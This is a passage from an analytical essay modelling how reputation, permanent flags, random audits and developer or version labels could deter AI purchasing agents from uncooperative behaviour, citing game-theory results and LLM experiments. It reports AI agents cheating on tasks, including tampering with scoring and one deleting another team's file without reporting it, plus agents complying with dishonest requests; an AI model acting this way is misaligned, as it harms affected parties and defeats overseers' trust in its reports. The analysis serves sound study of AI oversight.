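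In the simple model, a developer has a clear reason to keep quiet about an agent's refusals. The pool loses 3 for each refusal that counterparties learn about, so a developer that discovers one first earns more by correcting the agent in private. That would be good enough for future sellers if the developer did correct the agent, but they have no way of knowing whether it has.

OpenAI has nevertheless published some of its agents' misconduct. Fortune counted 19 published cases by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Sellers can't tell from such a list how often the agents misbehave unless they also know how many tasks the company examined and how closely. Suppose a careful developer's agents misbehave 40 times and it finds and publishes 20 of the cases, while a careless developer's agents misbehave 100 times and it finds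 and publishes five. Sellers who compare only the published counts will favour the careless developer, and both developers will learn to look less hard.

Outside assessors could correct for this if they can see how the monitoring works. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

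An assessor with this access wouldn't have to publish any agent's record. It could set up a trial market, have test agents keep sellers' goods 200 times and release them 200 times, and count how often the developer's monitoring flagged each kind of case. The difference between the two rates is an estimate of a. The assessor could also sample flagged cases and check whether the developer had acted on them and told the people affected.

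Assessors are less certain to look at ordinary commercial dealings. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, and a hotel that keeps a fallback order is minor compared with a breach of a government system. If only the deployer has the logs, an assessor at the developer may not be able to check these dealings at all. Sellers would also have to believe the results. Foreign customers of the Chinese dairy firms ignored official inspections that favoured the firms.

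## How much information about individual agents is needed?

If an assessor finds that a developer traces 5% of refusals to the agent responsible, sellers still have to work out whether that is enough. The rate could be ten times what they need or a tenth of it, depending mostly on how long a flag stays on an agent's record.

### Records that last one round

Suppose sellers remember only the previous round. In a fraction w of its dealings, an agent meets a seller who knows what that agent did. In the rest, the seller goes by the average of the agent's pool. An agent that refuses once saves c, and in the next round it loses b with the informed sellers but only b/N with the others. Helping pays when

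w + (1 − w)/N > c/b.

In a very large pool the second term vanishes, which leaves Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q > c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and N = 1,000, w must be above about 0.333, so the pool's average contributes almost nothing. Smaller pools need fewer individual records:

| Agents in the pool | Share of dealings in which the seller must know the agent's own record |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 3 | any share above zero |
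| 5 | more than 17% |
| 10 | more than 26% |
| 100 | more than 32.7% |
| 1,000 | more than 33.3% |

The share of dealings that require individual records is lower in a pool of N agents than in an unlimited pool by (1 − c/b)/(N − 1). Splitting 1,000 agents into ten pools of 100 therefore lowers this share by about half a percentage point, and splitting them into pools of ten lowers it by about seven. Making favours more valuable lowers it more than splitting the pool does. With b = 10 and c = 1, pools of up to nine agents need no individual records, and a pool of 1,000 needs them in about 10% of dealings.

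Splitting the pool does far more if one party decides for all the agents in the new pool. If the hotel runs k of the N agents and sets one policy for them, it bears k/N of the damage to the pool's average, so the condition becomes

w + (1 − w)k/N > c/b.

If the hotel runs 100 of the 1,000 agents, w must exceed 26%, the same threshold as for one agent in a pool of ten. If sellers can see that an agent works for the hotel, the hotel's agents form their own pool, so k equals N and sellers need no records of individual agents. A pool can therefore replace individual records if it has few separate decision-makers, even if it has many agents.

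Sellers also choose w by deciding how often to check. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model of stereotyping, donors rely more on group verdicts when errors are common and when b/c is low. A low b/c also means that sellers must check in a larger share of dealings to sustain cooperation, so they may check least often when checking is most needed.

### Records that last for good

A seller with a one-round memory can take at most 3 from an agent that refused. Permanent records allow much larger penalties. Suppose that refusing adds a, the attribution probability, to an agent's chance of being flagged, and that nobody ever helps a flagged agent again. Let δ be the chance that an agent has another round, so its career lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

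An agent in good standing earns b − c per round. A flag costs it all its earnings from the next round on, which are worth δ(b − c)/(1 − δ). Refusing saves c, so it doesn't pay if

a × δ(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ c, or a ≥ c(1 − δ) / [δ(b − c)].

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.99, an agent loses 198 if it is flagged. Even a 1-in-190 chance of that loss outweighs the 1 it saves by defecting.

| δ | Average career in rounds | Smallest a that deters, no false flags | Smallest a with 1% false flags |
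|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.55% |

The same condition deters an agent that is thinking of refusing in every round. The chance that such an agent is caught while it still has business to lose is

δa / (1 − δ + δa),

and a little algebra shows that the condition holds exactly when this chance is at least c/b. So the one-third threshold is still there, but it now applies to the whole career. With one-round records, a third of sellers must know what the agent did last time. With permanent records, a habitual defector needs only a one-in-three chance of ever being caught. This is how duration can replace visibility. Tirole's threshold at δ = 0.9 was 37% because each new partner had to discover the cheating afresh, whereas here one discovery is enough and 5.6% will do.

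If the hotel's agent has 5,000 dealings ahead of it, and each counts as a round, tracing one refusal in 10,000 would be enough. That figure assumes that whoever decides for the agent loses its remaining dealings once it is flagged. If the hotel can start a fresh agent after each flag, the hotel loses very little, however many dealings the flagged agent had left.

It also assumes that sellers refuse flagged agents and aren't flagged for doing so. Flags must therefore mark only unjustified refusals, or a marketplace or developer must exclude the flagged agents instead.

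### False flags and second chances

Now suppose that an honest agent has a chance f of being flagged by mistake in each round, and a defector has a chance of f + a. Good standing is worth less, because the agent may lose it anyway. The condition becomes

a ≥ c(1 − δ + δf) / [δ(b − c)].

With δ = 0.99 and f = 1%, the smallest a that deters is about 1.0%, double what it was without false flags. False flags end a good reputation after 100 rounds on average, and careers also last 100 rounds on average, so an agent's good standing lasts about half as long as it would without false flags. Half of honest agents will lose their business to a false flag before their careers would have ended.

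A more tolerant rule protects honest agents but weakens deterrence. With the same numbers, if sellers exclude an agent only after its second flag, they exclude 25% of honest agents instead of 50%, but a must be at least 2%. If they wait for the third flag, they exclude 12%, and a must be at least 4%. Each extra chance halves the share of honest agents excluded. It also doubles the attribution required, because a first flag hardly matters to an agent that is excluded only after its third.

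Tolerance can also make cooperation depend on how a market starts. In one example in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019), 2% of cooperative acts were recorded as defections. When one recorded defection was enough to lose good standing, the population always settled at the same level of cooperation. When it took two, the population settled at a high level if it started with good records and a low level if it started with bad ones. Clark and colleagues also let agents improve their records by cooperating, but this didn't raise the maximum level of cooperation.

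### How far can patience make up for poor evidence?

If the first flag is final and false flags occur at rate f, the required a never falls below f × c/(b − c), or 0.5% in the example, however long the agent's career. This limit exists because the rule discards information. Over the hotel agent's 5,000 dealings, an honest agent would collect about 50 false flags, give or take 7. If a is 0.5%, an agent that always refuses would collect about 75. Sellers who excluded agents with more than 65 flags would wrongly exclude about 2% of honest agents and catch about 87% of those that always refuse.

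Counting flags has its own weakness. A single refusal matters only if it happens to push the agent over the limit, and this becomes less likely as the count gets longer. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit that no system of rewards and punishments can beat:

gain from defecting ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ].

Detectability measures how much a player's defection changes the evidence. For flags, it equals a²/[f(1 − f)], so doubling a quadruples it.

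The square root comes from two opposing effects. When a review covers four times as many dealings, the business at stake is four times as large. But the random variation in the number of flags doubles, which halves the chance that one refusal decides the outcome. The incentive to behave therefore only doubles, so an agent whose career is four times as long can be kept honest with, at best, about half the attribution probability.

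The limit applies no matter who holds the information. Sugaya and Wolitzky derive it for a game in which the players see nothing, and a neutral mediator sees all the evidence and privately advises each player what to do. A developer with logs could be that mediator. Keeping the evidence inside the company therefore need not make cooperation harder, but a developer with weak logs cannot get around the limit by using them cleverly.

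### One average or a thousand ratings

A pool's average is poor evidence about any one agent, and it gets poorer as the pool grows. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) works out how much information a large group needs to sustain cooperation. In the model, each player's outcome depends on their action and on chance, which is independent across players. Everyone then sees a public signal that depends on the outcomes.

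If attempts to help never fail by accident, a single yes-or-no signal of whether anyone defected can deter defection in a group of any size, because each agent knows that its own defection would change the signal. But if 1% of attempts fail by accident, a pool of 1,000 agents that all try to help gets through only about one round in 23,000 without a failure. The signal then nearly always shows a failure, whatever any one agent does.

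Sugaya and Wolitzky measure information by channel capacity, C, which is the most that a round's signal can reduce uncertainty about what happened to each player. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit. The number of refusals in a pool of 1,000 agents can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits. A separate rating for each agent, showing whether it helped or refused, can carry 1,000 bits.

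They prove that cooperation is impossible when

(1 − δ)N / C

is large. Players then do nearly what they would do if they never expected to meet anyone again. With δ fixed, the information needed grows in proportion to the number of players. The table shows the ratio for δ = 0.99, with C in bits and as large as it could be.

| Public information | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of refusals in the pool | 1 | 500 |
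| A rating for each agent | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Having a thousand times as many agents only doubles the maximum information an average can carry, whereas the information in individual ratings grows in proportion to the number of agents. Sugaya and Wolitzky give market prices and team output as examples of aggregate information, and eBay and Airbnb ratings as examples of individual information. More reports from sellers don't help if every report names only the developer, because together they still give only a count across all its agents.

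The theorem describes how requirements grow, but it is much too loose to settle the case of 1,000 agents. With 1% accidents and δ = 0.99, the highest gain from defecting that it allows is far above the 1 an agent saves by refusing. It becomes restrictive only in much larger pools.

### Random audits

Ratings for every agent in every round would be expensive, but they aren't necessary. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider random auditing, in which each player's outcome becomes public with a small, independent probability. They show that nearly any outcome better for everyone than mutual defection is then possible if

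(1 − δ)N log N / C

is small enough. Apart from the factor log N, this matches the condition under which cooperation is impossible. No other way of collecting the same amount of information could therefore do much better in a large group. The factor also grows slowly: it is 6.9 for 1,000 agents and 13.8 for a million.

Group size matters because of how the proof works. Each player has an account that records its rewards and penalties over a long block of rounds. If bad luck pushes any account past its limit, cooperation stops for everyone until the block ends. A larger group has more accounts that could exceed their limits, so each needs more protection against bad luck. A rule that excludes agents one at a time avoids this problem because the others keep cooperating.

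In the hotel's market, an auditor could pick agents at random each round, check whether they helped, and exclude those that didn't. Suppose these checks are always accurate but can't distinguish accidents from deliberate refusals, and 1% of attempts to help fail by accident. With δ = 0.99, auditing about five of the 1,000 agents per round would deter agents from refusing.

Audits would wrongly exclude only about 0.5% of honest agents over their careers, compared with half under a system that falsely flags 1% in every round. An honest agent is at risk only if an audit coincides with an accident. Rare, accurate checks are therefore much better than constant checks that make mistakes. But agents must not be able to predict the audits, and the auditor must be able to trace each outcome to a particular agent.

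The auditor checks 0.5% of agents per round whatever the pool's size, so the number of audits still has to grow with the pool, from five per round for 1,000 agents to 5,000 for a million.

### Punishing the whole pool

David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow, because each would see that the project would fail without him, but that a thousand people couldn't, because each would try to leave the work to the others. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote this passage and prove a similar result. If all players' future payoffs must rise and fall together, cooperation is possible only if patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), grows exponentially with the number of players, N.

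The best collective punishment is a cutoff, with everyone suffering if too many players fail. Such a cutoff has to meet two requirements:

- One player's defection must be likely enough to trigger the punishment, or the punishment must be severe enough to make up for a small chance.
- Accidents must trigger it rarely, or the group will lose more than cooperation is worth.

In a large group, the number of accidental failures varies a lot, so one more failure seldom determines whether the total reaches the cutoff for punishment. If the group sets a cutoff that accidents alone almost never reach, any punishment is more likely to have been triggered by a defection. But a defection will then almost never trigger punishment, so only an enormous penalty will deter anyone.

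The growth is easy to see in the common example. Suppose 1% of attempts to help fail by accident, and sellers cut off the whole pool for good when the failures in one round reach a cutoff. With the cutoff that deters best, an agent's career must last at least this long:

| Agents in the pool | Cutoff | Average career needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 failures | 3 rounds |
| 1,000 | 16 failures | 51 rounds |
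| 10,000 | 151 failures | 17 million rounds |

A pool of 1,000 can therefore barely work with no individual records, if its agents last for 100 rounds. This is better than the rule b/c > N would imply, because a sharp cutoff and a permanent punishment give one refusal far more weight than a proportional response does. But even with the most lenient cutoff that still deters refusals, sellers would cut off a pool in which no agent refuses deliberately after about 72 rounds, because of accidents alone. Sellers would also have to know the accident rate and set the cutoff almost exactly right.

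The exponential requirement applies even if sellers can see what every agent did, as long as they treat all the agents alike afterwards. Publishing individual records therefore doesn't help if sellers still demand deposits from every agent with the developer's name.

Large human groups that cooperate usually punish the individual members who break the rules. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is a cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec, which monitors each member's sales. Violators can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. Members don't seem to comply out of fear that the whole cartel will collapse.

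### When copies fail together

These results assume that accidents are independent, which may be wrong for agents that run on the same model. A flaw in the model or a faulty update could make many of them fail in the same round. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that if players share accidents in groups of K, the impossibility theorem still holds with KC in place of C, so it rules out less as the groups get larger. If all N players share the same accidents (K = N), the limit no longer depends on the size of the pool.

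As an extreme example, suppose that in 1% of rounds a fault makes all 1,000 agents fail, and in the other 99% no agent fails by accident. If exactly one agent fails in a round, it must have refused on purpose. Sellers could punish the whole pool for that refusal without ever punishing an accident, and every agent would know that its own refusal would trigger the punishment.

Real copies would rarely be so uniform. They deal with different sellers under different instructions, so some of their failures would be independent even if others were shared. A few independent failures per round would again hide a lone refusal. If sellers could identify and disregard the shared failures, they would still face the original problem.

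A weaker impossibility theorem removes one obstacle to cooperation, but sellers would still need a punishment that works. The remark also concerns accidents, whereas copies of a model may make similar choices. If they do so because a developer set their policy, the developer bears the whole loss from a refusal, which is a separate reason to expect cooperation. But if each copy works out what is best for its own principal, their similarity may just lead them all to refuse.

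### Agents that always defect

So far we have assumed that every agent responds to incentives. Some won't, perhaps because a deployer has told them never to give up a fallback. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that if nobody can tell the agents apart, a small share of such agents can end cooperation among all the others, however patient the others are.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of being a bad agent, one that always refuses to help. There will be about ten bad agents, but nobody knows the exact number. If an ordinary agent starts refusing every time, a pool with ten bad agents looks like a pool with 11. Since 11 was nearly as likely as ten to begin with, even someone who sees the exact number of refusals in every round can't conclude that an ordinary agent is among those refusing. An ordinary agent can therefore copy the bad agents almost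 undetected and avoid the effort of helping.

When the expected number of bad agents, n̄, is fairly large, the chance of telling the two situations apart is roughly

1/√(2πn̄).

With b = 3 and c = 1, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound implies that ordinary agents help at most five times this fraction of the time. If 1% of agents are bad, that is 63% for a pool of 1,000 and 2% for a pool of a million. The bound requires uncertainty about the number of bad agents, because if everyone knew there were exactly ten, an eleventh would be noticeable.

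Permanent defectors do more harm here than accidental defections at the same rate. Accidents average out over time, so a patient observer who knows the accident rate can eventually notice one extra defector in a pool. But waiting doesn't reveal how many permanent defectors the pool would have had without the extra one.

Being able to identify agents changes the result, but only if sellers can use it to make defection unprofitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, find that cooperation in a large population can survive a few bad agents only if others can hold a defector's payoff below the population's average. In the hotel's market, helpers and defectors do equally well with sellers who go by the pool. A helper receives b more from each seller who knows its record and pays c to help, so it comes out ahead by

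wb − c.

This is positive when w exceeds c/b, so sellers again need to know an agent's record in more than a third of dealings if records last one round. A private list of the agents that cheated each seller isn't enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2020 paper points out that private grudges support cooperation only if each pair meets often, and the hotel's agent rarely meets the same seller twice.

Exclusion also fails if helping benefits everyone too much. Suppose each act of help gives its recipient 3 and every other player X, perhaps by making the whole market more trusting. An excluded defector still receives X whenever other players help each other. With c = 1, cooperation breaks down in large populations once X is above 1, even if everyone can identify everyone else. When X is below 1, patient ordinary players can keep cooperating if they see what everyone does.

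The source of rewards matters for the same reason. Players can't sustain cooperation by voluntarily paying those who help, because a defector can also refuse to pay and still do better than average. Compulsory fines can work, and so can payments from one party with enough money, as long as everyone knows it will respond to incentives and pay only those who help. A developer or marketplace could take this role by charging deposits and returning them to principals whose agents behaved, but it would need to know which agents did.

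### The thresholds compared

All the values below use b = 3 and c = 1.

| Arrangement | Condition | Main assumptions | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own record in a share w of dealings, pool average in the rest | w + (1 − w)/N > c/b | Records last one round; each agent decides for itself | w above 33.3% for N = 1,000; above 26% for N = 10 |
| Permanent exclusion after one flag | a ≥ c(1 − δ)/[δ(b − c)] | No false flags; no fresh start under a new identity | 0.5% at δ = 0.99; 5.6% at 0.9; 50% at 0.5 |
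| The same with false flags | a ≥ c(1 − δ + δf)/[δ(b − c)] | Honest agents flagged at rate f per round | 1.0% at δ = 0.99 and f = 1% |
| Random audits with exclusion | The same, with f equal to the audit rate times the accident rate | Audits are accurate and unpredictable; 1% accidents | About 5 audits per round for 1,000 agents at δ = 0.99 |
| Any rewards and punishments | Impossible if (1 − δ)N/C is large | Independent accidents | At δ = 0.99 and N = 1,000,000: at least 500 for an average, 0.01 for full ratings |
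| Punishing the whole pool | 1/(1 − δ) exponential in N | Independent accidents at a known rate of 1% | 51 rounds for N = 1,000; 17 million for N = 10,000 |
| Indistinguishable agents, some always defecting | Ordinary agents help at most 5/√(2πn̄) of the time | Number of bad agents uncertain, with 1% expected | At most 63% for N = 1,000; 2% for N = 1,000,000 |

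## How well does a developer's name predict what its agents will do?

The thresholds above assume that a seller can use a pool's average to help predict what an individual agent will do, which is true only if agents with the same developer behave alike. If half of a developer's agents always release goods and the other half never do, the average release rate is 50%, but no agent releases goods half the time.

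### What a name is worth

Suppose AI agents in general release goods 40% of the time. A seller hears that one of a developer's models releases them 70% of the time, and then meets the hotel's agent, which runs on a different model from the same developer. The seller should expect this agent to release goods between 40% and 70% of the time. The estimate should be closer to 70% if developers differ from one another much more than models from the same developer do.

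The usual measure of such differences is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical difference. If B is the variance between developers' averages and W is the variance among one developer's models, a good estimate for the hotel's agent is

40 + 30 × B/(B + W).

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between developers and 18 points among one developer's models. Then B is 100, W is 324, and the estimate is 47%. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the estimate would be 63%. A seller who waives the deposit only for agents estimated to release goods at least half the time would demand one in the first case but not in the second.

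The seller can predict better if it knows more of the developer's models. If it knew four models that averaged 70%, W/4 would replace W and the estimate would rise to 57%. But even if the seller knew the developer's average perfectly, its guess about any one model would typically be off by 18 points.

### Twenty-five models from seven developers

The results of a large experiment imply roughly those two standard deviations, 10 and 18. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games from experimental economics, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, tested cooperation. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. The options were labelled with neutral letters, such as J and F, instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

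In competitive games such as auctions, the models behaved similarly, so a counterparty would learn little from a developer's name. In the cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Developer | Models | Lowest | Highest | Average of its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 39.3% | 71.5% | 60% |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% | 49.4% | 49% |
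| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 38% |
| Google | 6 | 8.3% | 56.8% | 35% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 31.0% | 36.6% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 1.5% | 53.7% | 30% |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9% | 19.9% | 20% |

Anthropic's models fall into two clusters. Its four frontier models, the most capable ones in the test, cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. Two versions of Haiku, its cheaper model, cooperated about 40% of the time.

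Affonso calls the developer the strongest predictor of cooperation, ahead of a model's size or generation. The paper's supplement doesn't test this, because it gives each developer's average and range but not how much of the variance each predictor explains. The table below is a rough check based on the rates for individual models. It shows how much of the variance between models each way of grouping them explains. Even random groups would explain some of it, so the last column gives the average for random groups of the same sizes.

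| Models | Grouped by | Variance explained | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | Developer | 40% | 25% |
| All 25 | Frontier model or not | 36% | 4% |
| The 9 frontier models | Developer | 69% | 25% |
| The other 16 | Developer | 26% | 40% |
| The 14 from OpenAI and Google | Developer | 2% | 8% |

Whether a model is a frontier model predicts its behavior almost as well as which of seven developers made it, and far better than chance. The developer's name is very informative among frontier models, but only because all four of Anthropic's are close to 70%. Among the other 16 models, the name does worse than random grouping, and it barely distinguishes OpenAI from Google.

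A more direct test is to predict each model's cooperation rate from the average of its developer's other models. These predictions are typically off by about 20 points, compared with about 22 when the average includes all other models, regardless of developer.

However, the comparison between frontier and other models is flawed because the two groups faced different partners. The frontier models played only against simple programs, such as one that copies its partner's last move. The other 16 models also played against one another, and some of them almost never cooperated. This matters because most models respond to their partners' moves. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. The figures for Haiku 4.5 were 68.5% and 5.1%.

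Some of the apparent difference between Anthropic's models comes from how their partners behaved. Opus's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku's. With partners like Opus's, Haiku would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%, and the gap between the two models would have shrunk from about 31 points to 17. This adjustment probably overcorrects, since partners were also responding to the models.

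In Healy's theory, selfish workers can be deterred from misconduct by the threat that one bad worker will discredit the whole group. With a correlation of two thirds between workers, that threat stopped deterring them once firms initially estimated that more than 52% of workers were reciprocal. In Affonso's data, the correlation between two models from the same developer, B/(B + W), is only about 0.23, which would lower that limit to about 23%. Agents running on the same model are presumably more alike than two models from the same developer, so one agent's misconduct should reduce trust in its own model more than in the developer's other models.

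### What changes with a new version

How often a developer's models cooperate also changes over time. Google's Flash models cooperated 8.3% of the time in Gemini 2.0, 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. Its larger models became less cooperative, dropping from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Affonso tested the frontier models only once in each situation, but the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.3 (17% to 29%) and GPT-5.4 (40% to 57%) do not overlap.

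OpenAI's Mini models became less cooperative with each version, falling from 50.3% to 38.5% and then 6.3%, and its Nano models fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. But its larger models fell from 53.7% to 23.0% and then rose to 48.4%. The paper describes a steady decline across OpenAI's models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, which compares models from different size classes. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models each changed by less than two points from version 4.5 to 4.6.

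Two versions of a model can cooperate at similar rates overall but differ in how they treat a seller they meet only once. The tenth round is the closest these games come to a one-time meeting, because the partner can no longer retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of tenth rounds and Sonnet 4.6 in 59%, although their overall rates were only two points apart. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to 1.5% between the same rounds. Both of these models had overall rates above 50%, so a seller who relied on those rates in a one-time meeting would get far less cooperation than expected.

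Newer models have since replaced the ones in this experiment. By December 2026, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2, Google had Gemini 4, and Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how cooperative any developer's current agents are, but it shows how quickly a reputation based on older versions can go out of date.

### The same model under different instructions

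Affonso tested the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer normally gives. This isolates the developer's influence, but the hotel's agent would have a system prompt.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 of each kind and turned them into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. The table shows how often the programs cooperated with those that the same model had written to be cooperative.

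| Model | Aggressive instructions | Cooperative instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 99.9% |

The instructions explain 83% of the variance in these eight figures, and the choice of model explains 8%. Instructions this extreme exaggerate the deployer's influence, since few hotels would ask for pure aggression or pure kindness. Still, changing the instructions moved GPT-5.4 Mini by 97.5 points, more than the gap between the most and least cooperative models in Affonso's experiment.

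The four models differed substantially only under aggressive instructions, and in that case the developer's name was a poor predictor of their behavior. Google's two models were 54 points apart, nearly as much as the 60-point gap between the highest and lowest of the four.

Less drastic changes in wording also had large effects. Zúñiga Bolívar simulated populations of 12 players, eight of whom started out aggressive. Successful attitudes spread until all the players shared one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, aggression won in 24% of runs when the prompts for writing strategies described the game openly, and in 65% when they disguised it as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. With the open wording, aggression's share of wins ranged only from 12% to 36% across the four models.

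Zúñiga Bolívar nevertheless concludes that the developer is the strongest correlate of which attitude wins. The study can't really establish this because it includes only one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic, so any difference between those developers could equally be a difference between the two models. The rankings also depend on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro in Affonso's games, but less than half as often under Zúñiga Bolívar's aggressive instructions.

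Instructions also affect agents' behavior outside games. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without warnings against cheating. The strictest warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Affonso cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79% to 98% of requests to behave dishonestly, compared with 42% for people. If a hotel wants its agent to mislead sellers, the developer's good reputation may do little to protect those sellers.

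### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Choosing between J and F for points is very different from buying goods for a hotel. Affonso says that nobody has tested whether these patterns hold in negotiations in ordinary language. The patterns didn't even carry over fully between games, since the more cooperative models demanded as much as the others when bargaining over a sum of money.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, comes closer to deployed work. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and completing the task in a way that harms someone else. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using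 and didn't report it. The hotel's agent does something similar when it keeps a fallback that other buyers could have used.

Gray Swan has tested 20 models. These are some of the results:

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
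| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The developer's name helps somewhat in predicting whether an agent will cheat, because the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But it would be nearly useless for Google's agents, because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

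If half of Google's agents ran on each of those two models, they would cheat 35% of the time on average, which matches neither model's rate. If customers then moved to Neon until it ran 90% of the agents, the average would fall to about 13%. Google's reputation would improve although neither model had changed, and sellers would trust the remaining Flash agents more, even though those agents would still cheat in most runs.

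A developer's good reputation for one kind of conduct may not extend to another. OpenAI's models had the lowest average cooperation of the three big developers in Affonso's games, yet its newest models cheat least in Gray Swan's test. These results don't conflict, because they come from different models doing different things, but using the first to predict the second would have given the wrong order. Faisal also notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, a test where the overall ranking looked very different.

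Measured rates of cheating are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates in its own evaluations as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. A seller would still have to guess how a tendency to cheat on tasks relates to a tendency to keep goods on hold.

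### Which label predicts best?

A developer that is harmed by a bad reputation has a reason to make its models behave alike, but the evidence so far suggests that sellers shouldn't assume that they do. Sellers would do better to know which version they are dealing with.

The obvious objection is that a new version has no record. It doesn't need much of one, though. In Affonso's data, a seller who knew a developer's average perfectly would still typically misjudge an individual model by about 18 points. If a version cooperates 40% of the time, the average of n independent reports about it has a standard error of

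√(0.4 × 0.6 / n),

which is about 17 points when n is eight. With just eight reports, then, the version's own record is already about as good a guide as the developer's entire history. With 100 reports, the standard error is down to 5 points. In a market of 100,000 sellers, the developer's name would be most useful in the first hours after a release, before those reports arrive.

This assumes that the reports come from agents with similar instructions. If one deployer tells its agents to bargain hard and another tells them to be considerate, the version's average will describe neither deployer's agents. A label that combines version and deployer would therefore probably predict behavior best. This conclusion is an inference from laboratory prompts, because none of these studies compares how real deployers use the same version.

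Dividing agents more finely leaves fewer reports about each group. If a deployer's agents make 50 purchases a year, half on each of two versions, they would generate 25 reports per version. The standard error would be about 10 points, still well below the 18 points that remain if sellers know only the developer. A bigger problem is that a deployer can rewrite its instructions overnight without changing either label, so sellers should give more weight to recent reports.

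A deployer that sellers can identify also bears the full cost of its agents' bad name, provided that sellers act on the label.

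## Do AI agents act on one another's records and labels?

A bad record costs an agent nothing if the next seller ignores it. Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q > c/b, assumes that every donor who knows a recipient's record helps good recipients and refuses bad ones. Real software may be less consistent. Suppose that donors who know the record are more likely to help a good recipient than a bad one by some amount d. A good record then earns an agent an extra b in a fraction qd of its meetings, so helping pays when

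qd > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, d must be above one third even if everyone can see every record. If only half of counterparties know the record, d must be above two thirds. Several experiments with language models give a rough idea of d, although newer models have since replaced all those tested.

### Reputation compared with other remedies

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six models cooperated far more in repeated than in single meetings. It also tested reputation, mediation and contracts. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and a traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. Three runs of every combination produced more than 50,000 decisions.

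In the reputation games, models met a new partner each round and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Another version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and how those partners' own partners had behaved. The table gives average payoffs, from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma only |
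|---|---|---|
| One meeting, no mechanism | 7% | 10% |
| Reputation, richer history | 23% | 36% |
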